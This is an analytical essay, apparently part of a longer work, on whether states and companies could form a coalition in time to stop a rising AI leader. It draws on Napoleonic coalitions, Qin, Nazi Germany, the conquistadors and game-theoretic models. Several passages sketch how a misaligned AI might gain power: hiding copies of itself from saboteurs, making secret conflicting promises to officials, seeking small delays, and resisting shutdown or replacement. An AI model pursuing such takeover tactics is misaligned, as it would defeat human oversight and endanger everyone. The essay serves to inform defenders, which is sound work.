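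The model leaves out growth. If the leader in the first example doubled its power every six months while the others stood still, it would pass their combined 12 units in about seven weeks. The model also treats elimination by an ally as no better than elimination by the leader. That is reasonable if all the actors are states, but if the leader were a misaligned AI that might kill everyone, the actors with 2 and 4 units could sensibly prefer to ally with the actor with 7 and risk being eliminated by it.

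### Seven coalitions against France

The wars with France between 1792 and 1815 show how long great powers can take to unite. Four of those powers were strong enough to matter most.

| Coalition | Great powers that fought France | Great powers that did not |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria; Prussia until 1795; Britain from 1793 | Russia |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Austria until 1801; Russia, mainly in 1799; Britain | Prussia |
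| Third, 1805–06 | Austria, Russia, Britain | Prussia |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | Austria |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain | Prussia; Russia gave France some nominal help |
| Sixth, 1812–14 | Russia and Britain; Prussia and Austria from 1813 | None from August 1813 |
| Seventh, 1815 | All four | None |

All four fought France together for the first time in August 1813, more than 21 years after the wars began. They took Paris less than eight months later. Uniting therefore took most of the time, but even eight months of fighting would be too long against a leader that doubled its relative power every two months.

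Twenty-one years overstates how long the European powers took to unite against a would-be hegemon, because France was fighting for survival in 1792. Counting from the summer of 1807, by which time Napoleon had defeated Austria, Prussia and Russia, they took six years to unite.

*Balancing, Stability, and War* (Rosecrance and Lo, 1996) goes further and says that states did not balance against Napoleon, although he was surely as great a threat as the Soviet Union later was. The table supports the weaker claim that somebody was resisting him in most of these years, but the four never all did so at once before 1813.

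In November 1805, Prussia promised to mediate between France and its enemies and to join the Third Coalition if mediation failed. Because that promise depended on further talks, Prussia had still not entered the war when Napoleon defeated the Austrian and Russian armies at Austerlitz 29 days later.

The Sixth Coalition came together only after Napoleon had lost most of the army he took into Russia in 1812. Prussia and Austria joined when he looked beatable. This suggests that a coalition might form too late to stop an AI that is still getting stronger, especially since the AI might never suffer a comparable loss.

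In 1815 the same powers were much faster. Napoleon landed in France on 1 March, and by 25 March all four had signed a new alliance against him. A year earlier they had promised to stay allied, and their representatives were already together in Vienna. Napoleon was also far weaker than in 1807, so the comparison exaggerates the value of preparation, but existing institutions clearly saved time.

### Rivals who joined forces

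Some bitter rivals have united more readily. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gives seven examples:

- Athens, Sparta and other Greek cities against Persia
- Spain, Venice and the Papal States against the Ottoman Empire
- Britain, France and their allies against Russia in the Crimean War
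- Russia, Japan and the other Allies in the First World War
- the Western powers and the Soviet Union in the Second World War
- the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan
- the United States and more than 80 partners against Islamic State, with Iran fighting the same enemy

These cases show that deep hostility does not always prevent an alliance. The Chinese parties had been fighting a civil war for a decade, and Russia and Japan fought on the same side nine years after fighting each other. But MIRI chose cases in which a coalition did form, so the list does not show how often rivals succeed in forming one. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate an alliance against Germany but failed, and the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead.

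Some past coalitions against a common enemy formed late. Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement within three weeks of the German invasion in June 1941, but Britain had already been at war for 21 months. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, about five years before the Chinese parties began to cooperate. The Ottomans landed on Cyprus in 1570, and Spain and Venice did not form a league against them until the following May. The league won the battle of Lepanto that October, but Cyprus had already fallen. In each case the coalition formed only after the enemy had attacked, and the defenders still had enough territory or allies to recover. A leading AI's first open attack might leave its opponents with much less.

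### Sabotage by a single rival

A plan that needs only one opponent to act would avoid most of these delays. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes such a plan for states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to use AI to dominate everyone else, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state can expect this, none should try.

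Rivals would begin with spying and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, they could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not reliably protect itself. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

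They think the great powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers.

Sabotage takes little or no time to agree on, and a successful attack also delays the leader. But a rival still has to recognise the threat, which is hard if the leader keeps its best models private. If the rival waits for clear evidence, it might strike too late, but acting sooner might start a war over a harmless project.

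Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this danger of war is a reason not to race to superintelligence at all. If a superintelligence could disable other countries' nuclear deterrents, those countries would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They might believe, perhaps wrongly, that they could keep the war limited. The opposite problem is that a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country may not be believable, and so may not deter anyone.

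Sabotage also has a free-rider problem. Suppose each rival would lose 40 units in a takeover, while a rival that carried out sabotage would lose 10 through retaliation. Each would prefer that another rival do it. If two rivals are capable of sabotage, cannot coordinate and behave alike, then in equilibrium each holds back with a probability of 25%, so there is a 6% chance that neither acts. With five capable rivals, each holds back 71% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 18%.

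The leader may be better at sabotage than its rivals are. An AI good enough to threaten everyone would probably be good at defending its own networks and attacking those of its rivals, so the threat of sabotage works best before the lead becomes large. The threat is least effective against a misaligned AI with hidden copies of itself, because rivals would not know what to attack. A damaged project can also start again, so sabotage might only delay it by several months, which helps only if opponents use that time.

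### Agreeing before there is a leader

MIRI wants governments to act while they have time. It proposes an international agreement, probably led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from advancing AI capabilities until people can build superintelligence safely. The agreement would cover superpowers and companies as well as terrorists. Governments would monitor the production and use of AI chips, restrict exports, and secure compliance through inducements and the threat of enforcement.

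Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence could be enough, but MIRI expects some powerful actors to want superintelligence so much that no threat would stop them. It therefore thinks a coalition has to make superintelligence impossible to build. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. MIRI's moratorium would be enforced, which answers part of this objection, but secret work would still be a problem.

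Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about cooperation between states. They argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would most like everyone to hold back and races only because it expects the others to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the others do. In a trust dilemma, states need proof of each other's restraint more than they need punishments. Katzke and Futerman expect such proof to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. It seems doubtful that the two would be easy to tell apart in late 2026, when the leading companies use the same stock of chips for research and for serving customers, and sell models closely related to their most advanced ones.

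A halt would help a coalition act in time by slowing the leader and allowing negotiations to take place before the emergency. But most of the coalitions on MIRI's list formed against an enemy that was already advancing. MIRI accepts that people could object that the AI threat is not clear, external or even possible to defeat, and it expects the threat to become clearer with time. However, MIRI also observes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. If the halt worked, there would be no dangerous AI to point to, and members might still have to maintain the halt for decades.

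A group of middle powers could act without waiting for Washington and Beijing. The Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory, and Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. The group is small enough for Olson's bargaining to work. An embargo by these three would quickly slow the growth of a leader that depended on new hardware. The leader would still have its existing chips, and an AI could keep improving its own software on those. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, so they would find it very hard to join an embargo against the United States. They could more easily join one against a company or a misaligned AI, if the American government agreed.

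### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

None of the main initiatives of late 2026 commits anyone to act against an AI leader.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors might help the American government notice sooner if a company lost control of a model or began to hide its capabilities. But the accord does not cover Chinese developers, and it would do little to restrain the American state if the state itself were the leader.

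Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts would help signatories recognise a threat together, which matters when each will act only if it expects the others to. But the United States and China, the countries best able to act, would have to learn of the danger in some other way.

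Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal isn't binding, and a year would be very fast for a treaty. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the resulting treaty took effect in 1970. Yet even a year would be slow compared with the leader in the table, which goes from 10% to 31% of world power in that time even at the slower rate. The agreement the British prime minister wants from the G20 in 2027 would face the same problem.

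These steps could still save time later. The powers of 1815 moved quickly partly because their diplomats already knew each other and had a treaty to build on. Auditors, contacts for incident alerts and a half-finished framework would give governments a similar head start.

### Whether AI could speed up the defenders

Suppose opponents need three months to recognise the threat, 12 to agree and six to act. The total of 21 months is two months too long against the leader that doubles its relative power every six months. If AI halved the time for recognition and agreement, the total would fall to 13.5 months, leaving time to spare. If governments had instead agreed in advance, the total would be nine months. Neither change would be enough against a leader that doubles its relative power every two months, because the six months needed to act would take up nearly all of the available time.

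AI could plausibly speed up negotiations. It can compare drafts in many languages, work out which terms each side might accept and test a plan for loopholes overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues speculate that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, whereas human inspectors might learn secrets and pass them on. Such help could benefit a coalition of governments more than a leading state or company, because the coalition has more disagreements to settle.

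Ministers and parliaments would still have to consent, and they may not want to decide faster. The allies would also need an inspection AI that all of them trusted. One built by an ally could favour that ally, and one built by the leader could deceive them all. The leader could also use its own AI to prolong the talks or turn the allies against each other.

Deciding the response beforehand would save the most time. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several states disable AI projects together. If such switches worked on the leader's chips, action might take hours instead of months. Fully automating the response would be dangerous, though. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each month would have about a 70% chance of at least one in ten years, and each false alarm could shut down hospitals' computers or lead a government to think it was under attack.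 Software would also commit every ally to a conflict that one had started, much as alliances drew states into war in 1914. Governments could require officials from several countries to confirm a shutdown within a few hours, which would catch some false alarms and still be much faster than assembling a coalition from scratch.

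## Dividing opponents and defeating them one at a time

An AI leader can act to keep its opponents from uniting. It can split a coalition by making offers or threats to some of its members, or persuade bystanders to stay neutral. It can also advance in steps too small to be worth a war, or defeat its opponents one at a time and use what it takes from each against the next. The Chinese state of Qin, Nazi Germany and the Spanish conquistadors each combined several of these methods.

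### Why coalitions come apart

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) treats the maxim as a name for several related tactics. It analyses them with two games in which an outsider loses if the players cooperate.

The stag hunt, also called the trust dilemma, is one model of whether rivals will unite against a leader. Suppose two rivals would each gain 10 by resisting together. A rival that resists alone loses 5, and one that stays out gets 4 whatever the other does. Each should then resist only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to resist.

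Posner and colleagues consider three things the outsider can do: sabotage communication, offer bribes and impose penalties. In the example, a bribe of 3 for staying out raises how sure a rival must be that the other will resist from 60% to 80%. A threat that makes a rival lose 20 instead of 5 by resisting alone has the same effect, and the leader gives up very little if the threat works. Sabotaging communication doesn't change the payoffs, but it makes each rival less sure that the other will resist. The leader can also bribe only one rival. If that rival accepts more than 6 to stay out, and the other knows it, the other has nobody to resist with.

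The second game is a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat without knowing when it will end. Suppose two allies earn 3 each in every round they cooperate and 1 each once cooperation has broken down, while an ally who betrays the other gets 5 that round. If a betrayal ends cooperation for good, an ally does at least as well by staying loyal when the chance of another round is at least 50%. A one-time bribe of 2 for the betrayal raises that threshold to 67%. A leader that seems about to win also makes betrayal more attractive, even without a bribe, because its opponents stop expecting many more rounds.

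### Choosing whom to win over

Political scientists use the term "wedge strategy" for an attempt to prevent or break up a hostile alliance. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, Crawford (2011) argues that the wedge strategies likely to matter most rely on "selective accommodation", giving concessions or compensation to some opponents to isolate the others. An expansionist state can use it to get potential opponents to leave resistance to others, join its side or stay out of the conflict. Defenders can also use it, buying off a lesser threat to concentrate on the main one. Crawford's later book, *The Power to Divide* (2022), adds that the strategy works best when the offer is credible.

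*Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*, a seminar report by Lee (2022), lists questions that Crawford thinks a divider should ask. How much harder would the main opponent be to deal with if the target sided with it? Can the divider make a better offer than that opponent on what the target wants most, without help and within a reasonable time? Would neutrality be enough, since it is easier to get than an alliance? And would the divider's own allies accept the deal?

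Recent attempts to divide alliances have mostly failed. Lee summarises a study of six Chinese and Russian efforts to pull allies away from the United States between 2013 and 2021. Only one clearly succeeded, when Russia used arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Both countries tended to start with rewards and turn to pressure when those failed. The pressure sometimes backfired, as when Australia moved closer to the United States.

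The study found that rewards generally work better than coercion, as Crawford also claims. The political scientist Yasuhiro Izumikawa replies that there are enough historical counterexamples to need explaining, and that states turn to coercion when they perceive a grave threat. According to one of the seminar's speakers, the United States divided China from the Soviet Union during the Cold War by applying pressure first and making offers afterwards, which fits neither view neatly.

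One success in six is a poor record, but the targets were allies of the United States, which could usually match whatever China or Russia offered. A leader far ahead in AI might be able to offer medicines, weapons or economic growth that nobody else could.

### Steps too small to fight over

A leader can also keep each demand too small to be worth resisting. Suppose a country would lose 20 units in a war with the leader. If the leader takes 3 units a year, no single loss is worth a war. After seven years the country has lost 21 units, more than it would have lost in the war, and it is now less able to fight.

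If the country knew that more demands would follow, it should fight over the first one. But the leader can say each time that this demand is the last, and sometimes that would be true. An AI company could grow the same way, by taking over one government function after another. No single contract would justify seizing the company, but the government might eventually be unable to operate without the company.

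### The arithmetic of beating rivals in sequence

Suppose a leader has 30 units of power and seven rivals have 10 each. The leader attacks them one at a time, and each victory adds 3 units to its power after losses.

| Victories | Leader | All remaining rivals | Rivals needed to outweigh the leader | Rivals it must keep out of the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 33 | 60 | 4 of 6 | 3 |
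| 2 | 36 | 50 | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 39 | 40 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 42 | 30 | Impossible | 0 |

The leader meets the combined-power requirement only after its fourth victory, when it has already beaten most of its rivals. Until then, any four remaining rivals could stop it together, so a rival under attack needs help from three others. At the start, three rivals could stand aside without endangering the rest, but after the leader's third victory, every remaining rival has to help.

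Each victory also makes the leader's diplomacy easier. At first it has to keep four rivals out of the fight, but after three victories it has to keep out only one, and it has more to offer that one. Kaufman and colleagues similarly expect divide-and-conquer tactics to work best when one state is already becoming dominant, which is when the others most need to unite.

The result depends on the other rivals staying out of each war and on how much strength the leader gains or loses by winning. If victories added nothing, the leader would need five of them before it outweighed the remaining rivals combined. If each victory left it 3 units weaker, it would need six. If each added 7 units, it would need only three. The rivals can also grow stronger while the leader is fighting. If each surviving rival grew by one unit during every war, the leader would only match their combined strength after four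 victories, with 42 units on each side.

### Qin and the six other Chinese states

Qin was a fairly weak state in western China before it conquered the other six major states. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Hui dates its rise to the reforms it began in 356 BCE. It introduced universal conscription, chose officials on merit, gave land to registered men, and taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence. In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. From 356 to 221 BCE it started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of the 51.

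Qin's rivals were Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao. They formed only eight alliances in response to Qin's 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin, but not decisively. The six states also attacked each other in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting someone else.

Part of the reason was that Qin did not look like the main danger for a long time. Qi was stronger until about 288 BCE, and Qin helped redirect efforts to form a balancing alliance toward Qi. An alliance crushed Qi in 284 BCE. By the time Qin was the obvious threat, it had badly weakened most of the other states. At Yique in 293 BCE, it had 120,000 soldiers against 240,000 from Han and Wei, according to traditional figures that are probably exaggerated. Qin's general took the allies' strongholds one by one and destroyed their army, and neither Han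 nor Wei was a great power afterwards.

Qin also lied and bribed. In 312 BCE it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* was a little under half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. The king accepted, but Qin gave him only six *li*. He attacked in anger, without Qi's help, and lost more land. In 279 BCE Qin made peace with Zhao so that it could safely invade Chu, and it took the western half of the country. Qin attacked Zhao in 262 BCE. Zhao held out for two years, until Qin bribed officials at its court to have a capable commander dismissed.

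By 257 BCE, Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states combined could no longer match it. Yet ten years later an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Qin switched from small gains to conquest in 236 BCE and took Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

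Hui doubts that Qin could have won without its ruthless tactics, but she considers its reforms more important. They made conquest worthwhile, because Qin could turn a defeated state into ordinary districts that supplied taxes and soldiers. Many conquerors cannot do this, but an AI leader might do it very well if it could run a captured country's administration and data centres with its own software.

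The process took 135 years, which gave the other states many chances to correct their mistakes. Their failure suggests that time alone is not enough to ensure that states do so. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, 15 years after the last conquest, although later dynasties rebuilt the empire.

### Germany from 1938 to 1941

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 without a fight. It then demanded the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia had strong fortifications there and mobilised about a million men. It had an alliance with France, and a treaty under which the Soviet Union would help if France did. At Munich on 30 September, Britain and France agreed to let Germany have the region. Poland and Hungary soon took smaller pieces of Czechoslovakia.

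Hitler had called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe, but German troops occupied Prague the following March. The conquest helped Germany militarily, as roughly one in eight of the tanks it used against France in 1940 came from Czech factories. But it also led Britain to promise to defend Poland, which ended Germany's expansion by small steps.

Germany's next success was to keep the Soviet Union out of an alliance with Britain and France. According to *Germany Divides the USSR from Britain and France, 1939*, Hitler thought he needed Soviet neutrality to win if the Western powers fought for Poland, because neutrality would weaken their blockade. Three conditions helped him. The Soviet Union had not committed itself to anyone, so staying neutral required only a small change. Germany's one formal ally, Italy, was too weak to object and favoured a deal anyway. Germany could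 also offer Stalin territory that the Western powers could not, and the pact of 23 August 1939 secretly divided Poland and other parts of eastern Europe between the two countries.

Hitler also hoped that the shock would make Britain and France abandon Poland. About 1.5 million German soldiers invaded on 1 September, against about a million Polish soldiers, and Britain and France declared war two days later. The French army advanced a few kilometres into Germany and then withdrew. Soviet troops entered Poland from the east on 17 September. Poland, which had taken part of Czechoslovakia a year earlier when that country was divided, had ceased to exist by October.

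Germany defeated Poland before turning west, and the Soviet Union was neutral, so Germany avoided a major war on two fronts. In April 1940 it attacked Denmark and Norway, and on 10 May the Netherlands, Belgium and France. The two sides in the west were about equal in size, with roughly 140 divisions each. But the Dutch and Belgians had stayed neutral until then, which had prevented much joint planning with the French and British. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

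Britain used the same methods in defence. It tried and failed to win over Italy in the late 1930s, but had more success with Spain, which never formally entered the war even though its dictator owed his victory in the Spanish Civil War partly to German and Italian help. *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* argues that a British wedge strategy was a necessary cause of Spain's unexpected alignment.

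The coalition that defeated Germany formed mainly because Germany attacked its future members. More than three million German soldiers invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, while Britain was still fighting. On 11 December, four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Germany declared war on the United States. Twenty-six governments promised on 1 January 1942 to use their full resources against the Axis and not to make a separate peace.

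In the table's terms, Germany won its first wars, then took on two rivals much larger than any it had beaten before its conquests had made it strong enough to defeat them. A more patient leader might have kept those rivals out of the war for longer. A misaligned AI could avoid this mistake if it judged its own strength well, but it might also believe it had to hurry, for example if its developer was about to replace it.

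### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from three conquests that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes take over a much larger society.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and over 200,000 lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule and took the emperor hostage. He also defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and its survivors joined his army. An uprising drove him out of the capital in 1520, but he returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies to face 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The city fell in August, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled their allies too.

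Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He invited the emperor to a meeting, captured him and gave orders through him. After killing him, Pizarro ruled through other Incas. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. Resistance continued until 1572.

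In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the ocean's main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo counts the plan as complete by 1513, which is generous because Afonso's attack on Aden failed that year and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515. But he did take Goa and Malacca with a small force.

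Technology is only part of Kokotajlo's explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this kind of thing before, while the people they attacked had not.

Critics of the post, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease explains the American conquests much better. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor and many of his people. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca emperor and his heir, whose deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. On this view, the conquests are a reason to worry about AI engineering pandemics more than about AI using clever diplomacy.

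Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even if it had killed 90% of the people in Mexico and Peru, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards by hundreds to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people has less than a tenth of its former strength, because its government and army collapse. He added that Afonso took trading ports rather than civilisations. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three long histories.

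The population fell by 90% over several generations, mostly after the conquests, so that figure makes disease look more decisive than it was. The first epidemic in Mexico killed a smaller but still terrible share, and it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Disease seems to have helped him a great deal without being enough by itself.

Historians put much more weight on local allies than the popular story does. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, describes the search for allies as a routine part of Spanish campaigns. He thinks Manco Inca would probably have wiped out the Spaniards at Cuzco in 1536 if Andeans had not fought beside them. The number of these allies grew from under 1,000 to over 4,000. Restall considers disease and divisions among local peoples the conquerors' greatest advantages, followed by steel weapons. Camilla Townsend gives technology a larger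 role, including the ships that kept bringing men and supplies. Historians also stress that the conquests were slow and incomplete, and that Spain never controlled all of Yucatán.

Kokotajlo agrees that allies were crucial, and this is the strongest part of his argument. He is less convincing when he denies that the conquistadors had many failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived.

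At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, about 99% of Cortés's army was local, and it may have been similar in size to the Aztec army. A large coalition beat the empire, and the puzzle is how its smallest member ended up ruling the others. In 1521 the people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important allies, had little reason to fear a thousand foreigners. They could not foresee how many more Spaniards would come or how many of their own people would die.

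A government that allied with a small AI system against a foreign rival could make a similar mistake if it judged the system by its current size. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress those who don't.

### The separate bargains an AI leader might make

If the leader were a state, it could offer different countries protection, chips or access to its models, and it could also use treaties. *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* (Crawford and Vu, 2021) argues that states have used arms control to divide their adversaries by changing how threatened they feel and how far they trust each other. The leading state could offer its strongest rival a treaty limiting certain AI weapons. Even if both kept to it, the rival's allies might wonder what else the two had agreed.

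A company would probably try to win over its own government first. If that government protected it, foreign governments would have to confront that government to act against the company. The company could then offer its suppliers shares or long contracts and give some foreign customers better terms than others.

A misaligned AI could negotiate with thousands of officials, firms and other AI systems at once. It could promise the same thing to several of them, as long as they didn't tell each other about its offers. But nobody could make it keep its promises after it had won, so cautious partners would want it to deliver its side of the deal first. It could get around this by asking for very little. An official who delays a decision for a week has hardly changed sides, but a week could matter a lot if the AI's power were doubling every two months.

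### Making opponents harder to divide

An experiment in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) gives some idea of what helps people resist being divided. Students played in groups of three, with one as leader. The leader could take 6 units from one of the other two players. Half of that was lost, and the leader kept 2 units and gave 1 to the third player. The attempt failed only if both other players paid to challenge it. Leaders could also try to take from both players, but they rarely did so after the early rounds.

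When the groups changed every round and players could not communicate, leaders tried to take something 92.5% of the time in the later rounds. This fell to 75% when the two potential victims could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, and below 45% when they could also stay in the same group for all 50 rounds. The message from the favoured player mattered most. The two almost never challenged the leader together unless that player signalled resistance, and when both signalled it, they challenged the leader together about half to two-thirds of the time.

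Leaders also punished disloyalty. In nine games of one version, only the favoured player resisted in the first round, and in eight of those games the leader made that player the next victim. When Cason and Mui hid the players' identities from the leader, the rate of joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%.

The players were students competing for modest sums, and each leader faced only two opponents. But the results suggest that opponents should compare offers and agree on a response in private, then commit publicly at the same time so that the leader cannot single out whoever goes first. Private talks would be difficult if the leader's software carried their messages, so governments would need communication systems that did not depend on that software.

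Public commitments make defection more embarrassing, but they don't always hold. Britain and France promised each other in March 1940 not to make a separate peace, and France signed an armistice three months later. The Allies' similar promise of January 1942 held much better, partly because its main signatories never came as close to defeat as France had.

Practical help may be more reliable. Lee reports that the study of Chinese and Russian tactics advised the United States to make its allies less vulnerable to foreign pressure and to expose attempts to subvert their governments. In the stag hunt example, if the allies agreed to cover the 5 units that a member would lose by resisting alone, each would need only a 40% chance that the other would resist, instead of 60%, to make resisting worthwhile. Similarly, a country that depended on the leader's AI would be more willing to resist if its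 allies had a substitute ready.

A coalition's voting rules also affect how easily an opponent can divide it. Crawford points out that NATO decides by unanimity, so an opponent can block a decision by winning over a single member, even a very weak one. If each of the 32 members had an independent 95% chance of supporting a decision, the chance that all of them would support it is only 19%. If the rule required only three-quarters of them, the decision would almost always pass.

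A coalition is also stronger if its members contribute different things. If several cloud companies agreed to stop renting computers to the leader, one defector with enough spare capacity could supply everything the leader needed. A chip embargo by the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would be harder to break, because the leader would have to win back all three or find another source for whatever the holdouts refused to sell.

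## Siding with the rising AI

A leader doesn't have to divide its opponents if enough of them choose to join it. Each recruit both weakens the opposition and strengthens the leader. In the running example of a leader with 25 units and six rivals with 12.5 each, a rival that joins the leader narrows the gap between the two sides by 25 units, compared with 12.5 if it becomes neutral.

### Fear and profit

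Walt treats bandwagoning mainly as giving in to a threat. The weaker state makes unequal concessions and tolerates the stronger one's misdeeds. He accepts that some states join to share the spoils, but he tests his theory only on states that already faced a serious threat. Schweller objects that this test leaves out the states with the most to gain from joining an aggressor, which often had nothing to fear from it. He argues that states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get what they want. Since balancing takes a lot of resources and joining the stronger side usually doesn't, he thinks joining is more common than Walt believes.

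Neither Schweller nor Walt shows how often states join the stronger side for gain. Schweller gives examples from five centuries but doesn't count the states that turned down a similar chance. Walt examined whether the superpowers could buy allies in the Middle East during the Cold War and found that economic and military aid had little effect by itself. A leader that gives away AI services might likewise win few allies that way.

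Even under Walt's theory, some states might side with an AI leader. He expects states to balance when they are strong, when they can find credible allies and when the outcome of the conflict is still in doubt. If the leader were far enough ahead, every other state would be weak by comparison and have no ally with comparable AI, and the leader would seem certain to win.

Schweller describes several ways in which states come to join the stronger side:

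- In jackal bandwagoning, a state with ambitions of its own follows a stronger aggressor for a share of the takings. Germany helped Hungary to a strip of Slovakia in 1938 and let it have the rest of Ruthenia in March 1939. Hungary brought its foreign policy into line with Germany's and left the League of Nations that April.
- States pile on when a war is already decided, to claim a share or avoid punishment. Turkey wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War but declared war on Germany and Japan in February 1945, because the Allies were going to exclude countries that had not done so by 1 March from the conference that founded the United Nations.
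- States may also join what they take to be the wave of the future. Many poor countries were drawn to communism during the Cold War because they thought they could profit from it as the Soviet Union had. Schweller thinks the launch of the Sputnik satellite won over more of them than Soviet military pressure ever could.
- In the contagion or domino effect, one state's move sets off its neighbours. After Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization reached an agreement in 1993, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon reportedly sought similar ones. Only Jordan went on to sign a peace treaty.

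Sputnik is the closest parallel, since a leading AI could also win followers without threatening anyone, by curing a major disease or making a run of scientific discoveries. But such admiration can fade, and most of the countries that copied the Soviet Union stopped when its economy fell behind.

Different followers respond to different offers. Schweller calls states "lions" if they will sacrifice a lot to defend what they have but little to gain more, so a leader would find them hard to win over. "Lambs" will sacrifice little to defend what they have or to gain more, so a promise of safety may be enough. "Jackals" will sacrifice a lot to defend what they have and even more to expand, and they want a share of the gains. "Wolves", such as Napoleon's France, will risk their own survival to expand, and they lead bandwagons instead of joining them. A misaligned AI would be a wolf if it preferred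 a gamble on world domination to being shut down.

### Neutrality, trade and hedging

Many countries that don't resist a leader haven't joined it either. Schweller calls staying away from the threatened states "distancing", and compares it to the favour Odysseus won from the Cyclops, to be eaten last. A state that does this may hope that the aggressor will exhaust itself, stronger countries will step in as the danger grows, the aggressor's allies will quarrel, or the aggressor's people will replace their government. These hopes would be less realistic against an AI that grew stronger every month, and a misaligned AI would have no voters to remove it.

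Trade with the leader isn't bandwagoning, even though it makes the leader richer, because a customer hasn't promised to support the leader and may also buy from its rivals. Hedging means cooperating with the leader while keeping an alternative ready, such as a second supplier or an alliance with someone else. If the leader attacked a third country, a bandwagoner would help the leader, a neutral country would stand aside, and a hedging country could still choose. A customer with no alternative might have to side with the leader.

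### How a few followers can become many

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explains how people with different preferences can end up acting together. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must join before the benefits of joining exceed the costs and that person joins too. His main example is a riot, but the model applies to any choice between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each one.

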